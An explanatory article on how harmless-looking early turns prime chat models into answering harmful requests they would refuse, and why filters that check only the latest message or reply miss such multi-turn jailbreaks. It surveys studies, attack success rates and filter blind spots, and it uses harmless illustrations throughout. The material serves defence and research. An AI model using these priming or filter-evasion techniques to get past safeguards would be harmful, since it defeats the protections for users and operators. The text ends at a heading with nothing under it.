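# Harmless-looking early messages that prime a language model and evade content filters

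## What does it mean to prime a language model with earlier messages?

Priming a language model means putting text into a conversation that changes how the model answers something later. Most priming is ordinary, as when people explain what they are working on and get better answers. It becomes a safety problem when harmless-looking early messages lead the model to answer a harmful request that it would have refused at the start of a conversation. Services that check each message separately for harmful content may find nothing to flag in the early ones.

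### What the model reads

A language model is a program that continues text. In training, it learns to predict the missing word in a fragment of text. *Overlap in meaning is a stronger predictor of semantic activation in GPT-3* (Digutsch and Kosinski, 2023) gives the example "Paris is the capital of _____" and puts the number of such trials in the trillions. The trained model outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The software around it picks a token, usually at random in proportion to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The same text can therefore get different replies.

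In a chat, a turn is one user message and the model's reply. When the user sends a third message, the software joins the operator's instructions, the first two turns and the new message into one long text, which the model continues. This text, called the context, is the model's only record of the conversation, and it includes the model's own earlier replies.

Write *h* for the history, *q* for the newest message and *y* for a possible reply made of tokens *y*₁, *y*₂ and so on. Then

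P(*y* | *h*, *q*) = P(*y*₁ | *h*, *q*) × P(*y*₂ | *h*, *q*, *y*₁) × P(*y*₃ | *h*, *q*, *y*₁, *y*₂) × …

The history appears in every factor, so changing an early turn can alter the odds at every step of a later reply. Very small changes can matter. Digutsch and Kosinski measured how likely GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, was to produce "race" after "car". A comma between the two words made "race" about 2.7 times as likely, and a hyphen made it about 42 times as likely. They mention this as a problem that would have spoiled their own experiment.

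### Refusals and filters

Developers rely on two kinds of safeguard against harmful answers. The first is refusal training, which teaches the model itself to decline. They train the model on harmful requests and reward refusals, adjusting its parameters until a refusal becomes the likely continuation. The formula above applies to refusals as it does to any other reply, so how likely the model is to refuse *q* still depends on *h*.

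The second safeguard is a content filter, a separate program (often a smaller language model) that labels text as safe or unsafe and can block it. An input filter checks what the user sends, and an output filter checks what the model writes. Many filters check each message or reply without the rest of the conversation as context. Earlier turns therefore cannot affect such a filter's label, but the filter also cannot use them to interpret the message.

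A jailbreak is input that gets a model to produce what its safety training or filters should prevent. A jailbreak that works through early messages has to get past both. The earlier messages can lead the model to answer a request it was trained to refuse, and a filter that checks each message separately can miss the attack because it doesn't receive the conversation history. An output filter may still catch the harmful reply, so whether the reply is blocked depends on which texts each filter receives.

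### The same question about a bat

Suppose two people end their conversations with a chat model by asking the same thing: "What does a bat need over the winter?"

The first user has spent two turns asking what a wicketkeeper does and why some cricket matches last five days. The model replies that the bat needs a light coat of linseed oil and a dry place away from radiators. The second user has asked how limestone caves form and why the air inside stays at a steady temperature. The model tells this user that the bat needs a cool, humid roost where nobody will wake it, and enough body fat to last until spring.

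In an invented example, the model gives the sporting answer 30% of the time and the animal answer 70% with no earlier turns, and the cricket turns raise the sporting answer to 95%. The odds of the sporting answer rise from 30:70 to 95:5, a factor of about 44. Researchers usually report the natural logarithm of this factor, here about 3.8, because shifts measured that way can be added instead of multiplied.

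Nothing has gone wrong in either conversation, and a model that ignored the earlier messages about cricket would be worse. But a filter that receives only the final question gets the same text both times, so it has to return the same verdict.

### Where the word comes from

The term "priming" comes from psychology. Meyer and Schvaneveldt (1971), in *Facilitation in Recognizing Pairs of Words*, showed 12 high-school students two strings of letters at once and had them press "yes" if both were real words. The students took 855 milliseconds on average for associated pairs such as *nurse* and *doctor*, and 940 for unassociated pairs such as *nurse* and *butter*. This experiment did not test whether an earlier word affects a later one, but psychologists later showed the words one after the other and found the same kind of advantage. They call this semantic priming, and it has held up well. Buchanan,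 Cuccolo and colleagues, in *Measuring the semantic priming effect across many languages*, found it in data from 25,163 participants in 19 languages.

Social priming, the idea that incidental cues change what people go on to do, is a bolder claim and has held up much worse in testing. In its best-known experiment, from 1996, people walked more slowly down a corridor after working with words connected with old age. Doyen, Klein and colleagues (2012), in *Behavioral Priming*, repeated this with 120 students, using infrared sensors instead of a stopwatch, and found no significant difference (6.27 seconds with the old-age words, 6.39 without). They then ran it again with experimenters they had led to expect either slower or faster walking. The sensors recorded slower walking only when the experimenters expected it.

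Social priming studies in general have replicated no better. *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies* (Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues, 2024) covers 70 close replications, of which 17% gave a significant result in the original direction. Twelve of the 18 replications with an original author on the team succeeded, compared with none of the 52 by independent teams.

Language-model researchers mainly borrow an experimental design from psychology, in which they keep the target the same, vary what comes before it, and compare the results. They also borrow the claim that context changes probabilities, but not the claims that an unconscious mind is involved or that a passing word can redirect behaviour in general. The problems with social priming research give little reason to doubt the effect in models, because researchers can measure it far more directly. They can read off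 the model's probabilities, clear the context, and run the same question a thousand times with and without the earlier text.

### Priming measured in language models

*Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (Cai, Duan and colleagues, 2023) is the study closest to the bat example. It tested Vicuna, a small open model, and the January 2023 version of ChatGPT. Each model first read 44 sentences. Thirteen used an ambiguous word in one particular sense, such as *post* meaning a job, and another thirteen used a synonym instead. The model then gave a related word for each of 39 ambiguous words. ChatGPT's answers fitted the primed sense 53% of the time, compared with 33% for words with no earlier sentence. For Vicuna, the figures were 32% and 15%.

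The synonym sentences made no significant difference (38% for ChatGPT). This is slightly at odds with the bat example, where the cricket turns need not contain the word "bat". But each synonym sentence was one line in a list of 44 on unrelated subjects, a much weaker hint than a whole conversation about one sport. Another experiment by Cai and colleagues suggests that the ambiguous word need not occur earlier. Both models more often took *bonnet* to mean a hat when the user claimed to speak American English, and part of a car when the user claimed to speak British English.

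A language model can pick up the grammar of earlier text as well as its meaning. In *Patterns of Priming in Production*, Pucci, Li and Sinclair (2026) gave seven open models a sentence of the form "the woman gave the man the book" or "the woman gave the book to the man", and then the beginning of a new sentence to finish. All seven used the form they had just read more often than they did after a neutral sentence or no sentence, even when the new sentence shared no content with the earlier one. The effect was generally stronger when the new sentence repeated a noun from the earlier one. Shared function words, such as "the" and "to", also seem to matter. *Do Language Models Exhibit Human-like Structural Priming Effects?* (2024) reports that they help predict how strongly a model is primed, which researchers have not shown for people with this kind of sentence.

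Pucci and colleagues used base models, which are trained to predict words but lack the later training that turns a model into a chat assistant. That later training matters a good deal for priming. *Automatic or Controlled?* (Ren and Wang, 2026) compared base models with their instruct versions, which are trained to follow instructions, using 15 models in all. In one experiment, the models labeled nouns as living or nonliving, and each target noun appeared four times with other nouns in between. The score was the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one, the same kind of measure as the 3.8 in the bat example. By the fourth appearance, the score had risen by between 5.0 and 6.9 in all seven base models, however many other nouns came in between. In most of the instruct models, the rise was smaller and tended to fade as more nouns came in between, and in two of them repetition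 made the right label less likely.

In their second experiment, the models filled a gap at the end of a sentence. After the models had seen the target word three times, its log-probability was up by 2.1 to 4.1 in the base models and by 0.6 to 1.9 in the instruct models. If these are natural logarithms, the word became roughly two to six times as likely in the instruct models. Results from base models therefore probably overstate how strongly a chat model reacts to a repeated word, though the instruct models still showed the effect.

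Ren and Wang also replaced the models' own earlier answers in the labelling task with dots. Base models kept about 15% of the effect, and in seven of the eight instruct models it turned negative. Much of the priming apparently came from the model's previous replies rather than the repeated noun, although some of the drop may have come from the odd format of a transcript full of dots. This result is one reason to count a reply as part of the turn, because in a conversation the model writes some of the text that shifts it.

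*Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) reports that surrounding text can erase the correlation between a model's bias and cultural stereotypes, and that simple repetition cannot explain the change.

All of these experiments used harmless material, and the models whose size is public have at most 14 billion parameters, probably far fewer than the leading commercial systems. The experiments make it very plausible that early turns can shift a refusal, since a refusal is a reply like any other, but only tests on refusals can show how much.

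### Priming content and its neighbours

Priming content is earlier text that looks harmless alone but changes how the model handles a later request. The second half of that definition is a causal claim, and there is a way to test it. Let *H* stand for a harmful reply and *h*₀ for a neutral history of about the same length. The history *h* primes the model towards harm on request *q* if

P(*H* | *h*, *q*) > P(*H* | *h*₀, *q*).

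If a model gives a harmful reply 2 times in 100 after neutral chat and 20 times in 100 after the history *h*, then *h* made a harmful reply more likely. If the rate is 20 in 100 in both cases, *h* had no effect, and the request would have got through anyway with enough tries. The definition doesn't depend on intent, so an honest user can write priming content without knowing it.

Between 2024 and 2026, researchers published and named several attacks that work through harmless-looking earlier turns. These attacks are easy to confuse with some other techniques, and a harmless example helps to tell them apart. In this example, a book club's chat model has one rule, which is never to reveal the murderer in a certain detective novel.

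In gradual escalation, each message goes a little further than the one before. For example, the user asks about the first chapter of a novel, then the middle, then the second-to-last chapter. The later messages are close to forbidden content, so a filter could in principle react to one of them or to the trend. Priming messages, however, don't have to come close to forbidden content. The user might discuss detective fiction in general and then ask the forbidden question once.

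Someone who splits the task asks separately who was in the house, who had a key and who is left-handed, then uses the answers to work out who the murderer is without the model's help. None of the replies breaks the rule, and the questions could go to three different models that share no context. Priming, by contrast, only works if the messages share a context, and it ends with a reply that breaks the rule.

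Role-play framing is more overt. The user explicitly instructs the model to play a part, such as the murderer's lawyer. Injected instructions come from a third party. For example, the user might upload a review of the novel that contains an instruction to print the ending, and the user may well be the victim. Priming content differs from both because it contains no instructions.

Real conversations mix these methods. The opening messages of an escalation are often priming content, a role-play can build up over several turns that each look like small talk, and an uploaded document can shift the model's later answers without containing any command. When someone splits a task within one conversation, the earlier answers stay in the context and may prime the model for a more direct final question. Replacing the earlier turns with a neutral history shows whether they affected the model's answer.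 If they did, the case is not purely one of splitting a task across separate conversations. This test cannot distinguish priming from escalation, because an escalating history would also affect the answer. That distinction depends on whether any earlier message would look suspicious on its own, which is a matter of degree.

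## Which content filters miss it, and why?

Early messages can make a model less likely to refuse, but they have no effect on a filter that doesn't receive them. If a user ends a long, friendly conversation with an openly harmful request, an input filter that checks only the last message flags it just as it would have at the start. To get past the filter as well, the last message or the reply has to look harmless on its own, with part of its meaning supplied by earlier messages.

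### Keyword lists

The simplest filter checks text against a list of forbidden words or patterns, such as the format of a credit-card number. It is fast, and anyone can read the list to see why it blocked something. *SoK* (Wang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a survey and test of jailbreak filters, points out that the filter misses any wording nobody thought to include.

In the book club example, the chat model must not reveal that the gardener is the murderer. A keyword list containing "gardener" would stop a reply that names him, but it would also stop a harmless question about what the gardener plants in chapter two, and it would miss a reply that calls him "the man with the wheelbarrow". Running the list over the whole conversation would do little against priming, because the early messages need not contain any listed word. A keyword list does reliably catch exact strings, such as a leaked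 password or a particular slur.

### Input filters on the latest message

Most newer input filters are guard models, which are language models trained or instructed to label inputs. They can recognise a harmful request even when its wording isn't on a blocklist. But *Conf-Guard* (Zhang, Hwang and Loaiza-Ganem, 2026) reports that most of these classifiers were designed for single turns and cannot use the conversation history.

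A filter that could read the whole conversation may still be given only the newest message. Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, has a setting that does this, and its documentation gives performance and cost as the reasons. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, checks every message by default, but its guide *Include a guardrail with the Converse API* shows developers how to mark the latest message so that the filter skips the others (a word filter may still check them). The restriction can also be a bug. *Guardrail plugins only evaluate the last message*, an issue report for the website software Drupal, describes a pattern-matching filter and a topic filter that both receive the full chat history but check only the end of it. Other filters can't take in a long conversation. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, takes at most 512 tokens, or roughly 400 words, so *Efficient and Adaptable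 Detection of Malicious LLM Prompts via Bootstrap Aggregation* (2026) had to cut longer conversations to fit.

*LLaVAShield* (2025) explains that Llama Guard 4, another Meta model, accepts a whole conversation but classifies only the last speaker's contribution in each call. Earlier turns can affect that classification, so it is not a per-message filter. Whether a filter has the blind spot depends on which text it receives, regardless of which message it labels.

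Wang and colleagues measured how many jailbreak attempts input filters miss, using guard models that are now fairly old. WildGuard let through 3% of 1,000 single-prompt jailbreaks collected from the internet, but 76% of 600 multi-turn attempts. GuardReasoner let through 1% and 74%, and Prompt Guard 0% and more than 99%. Many attempts that got past the filter still failed, because the model behind it, Llama-3-8B, refused most of the multi-turn attempts itself. Without a filter, 23% of the multi-turn attempts succeeded, compared with 15% when WildGuard screened the input.

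Zhang and colleagues made a stricter comparison on multi-turn attacks written by people, setting each filter's threshold so that it wrongly stopped 5% of harmless conversations. Five guard models that judged only the user's message, without the history, let 70% to 99% of the attacks continue past the first malicious message. WildGuard, the best of the five, missed at most 12% of attacks written by another language model. Most likely, the harmful purpose was more obvious in single messages of the automated attacks, which made them easier for an input filter to catch.

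### Output filters on the reply alone

An output filter is harder to get around because it checks the text the attacker wants. Dangerous instructions written out in full are dangerous regardless of the earlier conversation, and a filter that checks them can block them. AWS gives a harmless example in which the operator has banned heavy metal as a topic. The request "List all genres of rock music" contains nothing to block, but the reply mentions heavy metal, and the output filter catches it.

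Priming therefore defeats an output filter only when the reply also looks harmless without its context. In the book club example, "The gardener did it" clearly breaks the rule on its own. "Yes, the second of those two" gives away just as much to someone who has read the question, but a filter that checks only the reply can't detect that. An output filter can also miss harm that builds up over several replies. *THRD* (2026), which proposes a defence against multi-turn attacks, points out that one partly helpful reply is rarely a complete violation, even when it shows that the conversation is moving towards one.

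Output filters also miss replies they should catch. Wang and colleagues tested versions of the guard models that read the reply together with the user's message. On the 600 multi-turn attempts, the attack success rate fell from 23% without a filter to 22% with Llama Guard, 15% with WildGuard and 11% with GuardReasoner. In a second test, with 100 harmful requests, the attacking program adapted to the model's replies. Its success rate was 91% without a filter and 95% or 96% with one, so the filters did not help.

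A separate judge, GPT-4o, had given the highest harm score to every reply counted as a success. The guard models may have missed some of these replies because the replies looked harmless without the earlier turns, or because the models were too weak to recognise harm in the replies themselves. The test can't distinguish between these explanations.

Zhang and colleagues also report discouraging results. They ran the human-written attacks against a model they had instructed to put compliance before safety, so that its own refusals would block few of the attacks. At the same 5% false-alarm rate, four guard models that did not see the conversation history let at least one harmful reply through in 56% to 88% of conversations. The same models did somewhat worse when they checked the user's messages instead.

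### Both filters side by side

An input filter and an output filter used together catch both openly harmful requests that get vague answers and innocent-looking requests that get openly harmful answers. An attack gets past them only if the request and the answer both look harmless.

Suppose the input filter and the output filter each miss 20% of attacks. If their misses were unrelated, only 4% of attacks would get past both (0.2 × 0.2). But the misses are probably related when messages depend on the conversation history. For example, someone in the book club asks, "Was it the person we talked about first?" and the model replies, "Yes." Neither the question nor the answer names anyone, so both filters fail for the same reason. If every attack that gets past the input filter is like this, close to 20% of attacks get past both.

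The input filter also reads only the question and the output filter only the answer, so neither can judge the two together. An exchange classifier can, because it reads the reply along with the input that led to it, but it still can't identify "the person we talked about first" without the earlier turns.

### Two histories, one last message

A filter that receives only the last message, *q*, has to treat any two conversations that end with *q* the same way. This is a safety problem when answering *q* is safe after one history and harmful after the other. Wherever the operator sets the threshold, the filter passes both conversations or blocks both, so it gets one of them wrong.

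A larger guard model or more training data would not change this, because the information that separates the cases never reaches the filter. Adding randomness doesn't help either, because a filter that blocks *q* with probability *p* is equally likely to block the harmful conversation and the harmless one. Researchers often summarise a detector by its AUROC, the chance that it scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. On a set of such conversation pairs, every per-message input filter has an AUROC of exactly 0.5 (counting ties as half). The same reasoning applies to an output filter when two histories lead to the same reply.

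Pairs like this are easy to find, at least by human judgement. *Useless but Safe?* (2026) builds on CASE-Bench, a benchmark of 450 queries from 45 risk categories. Each query has one safe and one unsafe context, and 21 annotators judged each combination. The researchers left out four categories because context made little or no difference to the annotators' verdicts. In one of these, annotators had rated every query unsafe regardless of context. In the other 41 categories, the verdict on the same query depended at least partly on its context. CASE-Bench attaches contexts to queries instead of using the final messages of real chats, so it shows that context can change the verdict but not how often attackers exploit this.

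An operator who blocks both conversations gets false alarms, and one who passes both lets the attack through. A filter that reads the history can do better. In *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures*, Qiu and Li (2026) ran one detector on each user message alone and then on the accumulated user messages, with the same threshold. It classified whole conversations more accurately with the accumulated messages. Some of the harmless conversations in their test used toxic vocabulary for an innocent purpose, and such messages look worse without their history. The gain may not carry over to priming, because the attacks in the test used word-substitution ciphers, which work differently.

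This argument applies fully only when the last messages really are the same, and in practice they often differ. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) tested GradSafe, a detector that uses a model's gradients (the changes that training on a given text would make to its parameters). Using only the latest user message, GradSafe separated human-written multi-turn attacks from ordinary conversations with an AUROC of 0.81, so the final messages in those attacks still tended to look different from what ordinary users write. Llama Guard 3 scored below 0.5 on the same comparison. The researchers' explanation is that a prompt classifier can't easily catch an intention that stays hidden until the model replies. A per-message filter can therefore be of some use against the attacks people actually write, but an attacker can bring its performance closer to chance by making the last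 message more ordinary.

### When every turn passes and the conversation fails

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, give a formal condition for this kind of failure, as the basis for a set of detectors and a benchmark. Let *S* be a conversation with turns *t*₁ to *t*ₙ, and let *y*(*S*) = 1 mean that the conversation as a whole violates the policy. A turn-level score *g*(*t*ᵢ) between 0 and 1 rates turn *i* from that turn alone, and the filter acts when the score reaches a threshold τ. A second score, *G*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁), rates the same turn using the turns before it and has its own threshold, θ. The failure occurs when all of these hold:

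- *y*(*S*) = 1
- max *g*(*t*ᵢ) < τ
- max *G*(*t*ᵢ | *t*₁, …, *t*ᵢ₋₁) ≥ θ

In words, the conversation breaks the policy and no single turn looks risky enough to stop, but a score that uses the history crosses its threshold. A turn includes the user's message and the reply, so the second line excludes more conversations than a simple input filter would catch. Here are invented scores for a four-turn conversation, with τ = 0.5 and θ = 0.6.

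| Turn | Score from the turn alone | Score using the history |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.72 |

The highest turn-level score is 0.30, well under the 0.5 threshold, so the turn-level filter passes every turn. The history-based score reaches 0.72 at the fourth turn, above the 0.6 threshold. If the conversation does break the policy, it meets the condition.

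Lowering τ to 0.25 would catch the fourth turn, but it would also block a harmless conversation that ends with an identical turn, because both turns score 0.30. No value of τ separates the two conversations. A history-based filter might score the harmless one 0.12, so a threshold of θ = 0.6 would let it through and still block the harmful one.

The third line of the definition requires only that some history-based score cross θ, and a useless function that gives every conversation a score of 1 would do that. The line is meaningful only if harmless conversations mostly stay below θ, which a researcher has to test separately. The definition also covers tasks split into innocent pieces, which aren't priming. It excludes successful priming that leads the model to write something plainly harmful by itself, because a competent turn-level filter gives that turn a high score and the second line fails.

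### A hundred messages with a persistent user

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) studied what happens to both sides of a conversation as it gets longer. They tested the open models GPT-OSS-20B (OpenAI), Llama-3.2-3B (Meta) and Gemma-4-26B (Google). Each conversation began with one of two harmful requests, either for specialised medical advice or for dangerous information about weapons. A second copy of the same model then played a user who kept pursuing that request. Llama Guard 4 labelled every reply as safe or unsafe.

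They counted depth in messages. The opening request is depth 0, the model's replies have odd depths and the simulated user's messages have even ones, so depth 11 is the model's sixth reply. For short conversations, they generated two versions of every message after the opening request, which gives a tree with 2,048 replies at depth 11. They generated ten such trees for each model and request. A full tree soon becomes too large to compute, so for long conversations they sampled 2,500 separate paths per model and request, each to depth 101, the fifty-first reply.

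In one of the Llama trees, safe replies fell from nearly all at the start to about 45% at depth 11. The averages for every combination of model and request show a similar drop, and a further one in the long runs:

| Model | Request | Safe at depth 1 | Safe at depth 11 | Safe at depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
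| Llama-3.2-3B | medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B | medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B | weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

Llama Guard labelled many of the simulated user's early messages unsafe. In the long runs, the share labelled safe generally rose and, after depth 30 to 40, stayed near or above 50% for much of the conversation, while the model's replies became less safe. An input filter that checked only the latest message would therefore have had less to flag just as the replies were getting worse. Salmani and Lewis take this as a sign that the replies depended on the accumulated history and not only on how harmful the newest message was.

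A message that Llama Guard labels safe may still pursue the harmful goal indirectly or refer back to it, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of length, repetition and the model's own earlier concessions. Because the experiment used two requests and one automated judge, it can show that such a decline happens but not how common it is.

The study is also an imperfect example of harmless-looking early messages, because the harmful request came first. A filter that caught it would have ended the conversation at depth 0. Llama Guard 4 flagged every reply that the study counts as unsafe, so the same guard model, used in the same way to block replies, would have stopped all of them. The figures show how the models' refusals weakened and how an input filter could lose its signal, but not that harmful replies got past an output filter.

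### When the filter sees an action but not the situation

The same gap exists for agents, which are models that take actions such as running commands or making payments. In *When Context Flips, Safety Breaks*, Choi and Kwon (2026) wrote 24 scenarios in which a normally cautious action becomes harmful because the situation has changed. In one, a background process on a file server is writing a lot of data, which fits a scheduled compression job, so it makes sense to log the event and wait for a person to review it. Then a monitor reports that the process is overwriting thousands of files with what looks like encrypted data. Waiting is now harmful, even though the action is still worded "log and wait".

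Three of Choi and Kwon's filters received only the proposed action: a pattern-matching filter, Llama Guard 4 and a language model that applied a fixed company policy. They caught none of the 24 harmful actions, nine of which the researchers had rated catastrophic. A fourth filter, a language model that received both the action and the current situation, caught all 24 harmful actions and allowed all 24 correct ones.

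The first three filters did work on easier cases. Of six openly destructive actions, the pattern-matching filter and the policy judge caught all six, and Llama Guard 4 caught three. The policy judge was strict enough to block six of the 24 correct actions, but it still caught none of the traps.

Nobody in these scenarios tries to manipulate the agent through conversation, so the results don't measure how often priming succeeds. Choi and Kwon also built the traps to look safe in isolation, so a filter that sees only the action was almost certain to score zero. They describe the fourth filter as an upper bound because they gave it the facts that made each action harmful. A filter reading a long chat would have to find those facts itself.

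## Why does the model answer differently after the earlier messages?

The model, unlike a per-message filter, has the whole conversation in its context, so missing information can't explain why it answers a request that it would have refused at the start.

Researchers have suggested three main explanations. One is that the history makes the request look harmless. In the book club, "Who did it?" on its own is plainly a request for the murderer's name, but after a long discussion of how detective writers plant clues, it looks more like part of a lesson in plotting. If the model refuses based on how harmful the text looks, a history like this makes refusal less likely.

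Another explanation is that the model continues the pattern of its own earlier replies. Once it has answered five questions in full, a refusal would break that pattern.

The remaining explanation is that developers may have taught refusal mostly with single messages. The model would then have learned to refuse harmful requests that arrive alone, but it may not refuse them at the end of a long conversation.

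These explanations could all be true at once, but they make different predictions. If the history makes the request look harmless, the model's internal signs of harm should weaken as the history grows. If the model is continuing its own replies, hiding those replies should make it refuse again. If the training was too narrow, defences built from single messages should fail on conversations, and training on conversations should help.

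### Longer dialogues, more unsafe replies

Zhu, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *SafeMT*, offered a similar list of explanations after testing 17 models that accept images as well as text. They collected 2,000 harmful requests, each with a picture, and had commercial models write dialogues of two, four, six and eight turns around each request. For all 17 models, the attack success rate was higher with eight turns than with two. GPT-4o's rate was 15% for the request alone, 36% with two turns and 51% with eight. For Llama-3.2-90B, the figures were 11%, 19% and 42%.

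Besides being longer than the request alone, the dialogues used disguises such as role-play, and the researchers rewrote passages in which the commercial models had refused. The jump from the request alone to two turns therefore includes the effect of the disguises. The rise from two to eight turns is better evidence about length, although each length was a different text.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that models "forget" their safety rules as a dialogue goes on, that users can split a harmful request into innocent-looking parts, and that models keep up the cooperative style of their earlier replies. A model's parameters don't change during a conversation, so it can't literally forget its training, but that training may have less influence as the conversation gets longer. Splitting doesn't explain why a model would answer an openly harmful request.

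They also trained a small model to read each dialogue, guess the harmful request behind it, and add that guess and a matching safety rule to the main model's instructions. This made most of the models they tested clearly safer, which they take as a sign that reminders work. But the added text also spelled out the request, so it would have helped just as much if the problem had been that the dialogue made the request look harmless.

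### A model hardened with circuit breakers

Bullwinkel, Russinovich and colleagues (2025), in *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks*, looked for an answer in the model's internal representations. They compared two versions of Llama-3-8B, an open model from Meta. One had ordinary refusal training, and other researchers had further trained the second with a defence called circuit breakers.

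Circuit breakers act on a model's activations, the lists of numbers that each layer produces for every token as the model reads a text. In Llama-3-8B, each list has 4,096 numbers. Researchers can treat a list as a direction in space and compare two lists by the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

To install circuit breakers, the researchers kept a frozen copy of the original model and trained a second copy on examples of harmful and harmless text. If *a* stands for the original's activations on a harmful text and *b* for the second copy's activations on the same text, the training penalty is

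max(0, cos(*a*, *b*)).

The penalty reaches zero when *b* is at right angles to *a*. By then the second copy no longer processes harmful text as the original did, which is meant to stop it from continuing a harmful reply. A separate penalty keeps its activations on harmless text close to the original's.

Circuit breakers work well against single-turn attacks. The technique's developers reported an average success rate of 3.8% for kinds of single-turn attack that they had not used in training. Bullwinkel and colleagues ran an automated multi-turn attack that escalates gradually, with 20 attempts at each of ten harmful goals. It succeeded 64.2% of the time against the ordinary model and 54.2% of the time against the model with circuit breakers.

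The gap between 3.8% and 54.2% suggests that the defence doesn't carry over well from single messages to conversations, as the training explanation predicts. But the gap doesn't cleanly measure what the earlier turns contribute, because the two figures come from different attacks and evaluations. Each multi-turn attempt also allowed up to ten turns and ten chances to back up and try again, so some of the gap may come from the extra tries. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that the automated judge didn't always agree with their definition of success, so they carried out five attacks by hand for closer study.

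### Reading the same reply with more and more history

To find out how the model represents a harmful reply, the researchers first trained probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activations. They used 2,400 harmless and 2,400 harmful single-turn exchanges, and the probes learned to tell which group a reply came from using the activations of each token in it. On held-out data, the probe for the ordinary model was right 99.7% of the time, and the probe for the hardened model was right 99.9% of the time.

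They then took the final harmful reply from each of the five conversations and had the model reread it with different amounts of history. The model first read the reply with only the last user message, then with the last two turns, then the last three, and so on up to the whole conversation. In the book club, this would mean keeping the reply "It was the gardener" and adding back the earlier discussion one turn at a time.

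Each time, the researchers counted what share of the reply's tokens the probe labelled harmful. The reply was always identical, so any change in the share had to come from the history. In both versions of the model, the share tended to fall as the history grew. In all but one of the five conversations, the largest drop came from adding a single earlier turn. With the whole conversation included, the activations were closer to those of harmless text than harmful text.

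When the researchers replaced the conversation with a direct statement of the harmful goal and kept the reply unchanged, the share rose considerably every time. They suggest that the model's activations stay in a "benign" region from turn to turn because no message in the attack is openly harmful. In their explanation, the model has enough context by the last turn to write the harmful reply without representing it as harmful.

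To examine the model's own part in the conversation, Bullwinkel and colleagues removed the speaker labels by putting the entire history into a single user message. The probe's results hardly changed, and the model generally still complied. So it apparently makes little difference whether the earlier replies are labeled as the model's. This also rules out the simplest version of the training explanation, that the number of messages is what matters. If training left a gap, it was for long texts in which the harmful purpose is spread out, regardless of how many messages they are split into.

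In the other test, the researchers masked the model's earlier replies so they could not influence the final one. In some conversations, the probe then labelled more of the final reply as harmful. In others, the change was much smaller, and the researchers suspect that the user's messages had most of the influence there. These results only partly support the explanation based on the model's own replies. Ren and Wang saw a stronger effect when they replaced a model's earlier answers with dots in a harmless labelling task, but that task repeated the same kind of question and answer many times, which gives a model a much clearer pattern to continue.

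### How much five conversations can show

All five conversations were successful attacks. To show that a weaker harmfulness signal leads to compliance, researchers would also need to find a stronger signal in failed attacks. They could also raise the signal artificially during an attack that would otherwise succeed and see whether the model refuses. Bullwinkel and colleagues did neither, so the lower signal could be a side effect of whatever made the model comply.

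The timing of the measurement also matters. The probes read the final reply, which exists only once the model has begun to comply. The model's decision to refuse or answer usually shows in the first few words and depends on how the model represents the request.

It is also unclear what the probes detect. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained them on single-turn exchanges and then applied them to conversations, and they acknowledge that the probes may be responding to some other difference between the two. The sharp drop after one added turn makes this a concern, because a probe that had learned to associate harm with replies to a lone message might show the same drop after a turn about the weather. The study doesn't test this with neutral histories of the same length. The probes' high accuracy doesn't settle the matter either. The researchers apparently split their data by token, so tokens from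 one reply could be in both the training data and the test data, which makes the test easier.

The study covers only one attack method, which escalates gradually, so some of its later messages may not count as priming content. Both models are versions of one small model from 2024. But the five conversations show fairly clearly that conversation history can change how a model represents the same text, and that a defence trained on single-turn examples can miss the result.

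### Jailbreaks in general

Most research on harmfulness signals inside models uses jailbreaks that fit in one message. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2026) studied 26 types of these jailbreaks on seven open models. To find a direction for harmfulness, they averaged the difference in activations between harmful questions and harmless rewrites of the same questions. Adding this direction to a model's activations made it refuse harmless questions, so the direction affects behaviour.

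In most of the models, successful jailbreaks lowered the signal at the end of the user's message. But the jailbreaks that lowered it most were not the most successful. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, one jailbreak lowered the signal only a little and succeeded about 96% of the time.

Ball and colleagues also calculated the average change that each kind of jailbreak makes to a model's activations, then subtracted that change while the model answered jailbreak requests that had previously worked. In Vicuna 13B, only 2% still worked on average. When they left the harmfulness part out of what they subtracted, 48% did, and when they subtracted a random direction of the same size, 66% did. So restoring the harmfulness signal provided much of the protection in this model, but not all of it. In MPT 7B, leaving out the harmfulness part made almost no difference (5% against 7%). A weaker harmfulness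 signal is therefore a common reason jailbreaks work, but it can't be the only one.

Alternatively, the model may detect the harm and answer anyway. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured a harmfulness signal at the end of the user's message and a refusal signal just before the reply begins. One attack gave the model a persona and lowered only the refusal signal. A second reworded the request and lowered only the harmfulness signal. A third hid the request in computer code and lowered both.

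The harmfulness signal came back once the model was writing the harmful reply, strongly for the first two attacks and more weakly for the one using code. This seems to conflict with Bullwinkel and colleagues' finding that replies looked mostly harmless after a full conversation. A long history may keep a reply looking harmless when a single deceptive message can't. The methods also differ. Chua and colleagues measured the signal at the token where it peaked for each kind of attack, which makes it easier to find.

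They then trained models so that the two signals would rise together on harmful text. The average attack success rate fell by a factor of about 4.7 on both Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and the models did not refuse harmless requests more often. This fits the idea that a model can recognise harm without refusing, and that reconnecting the two helps. Part of the gain may simply come from the written refusals to harmful requests that the training also included.

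### Harm signals that grow during a conversation

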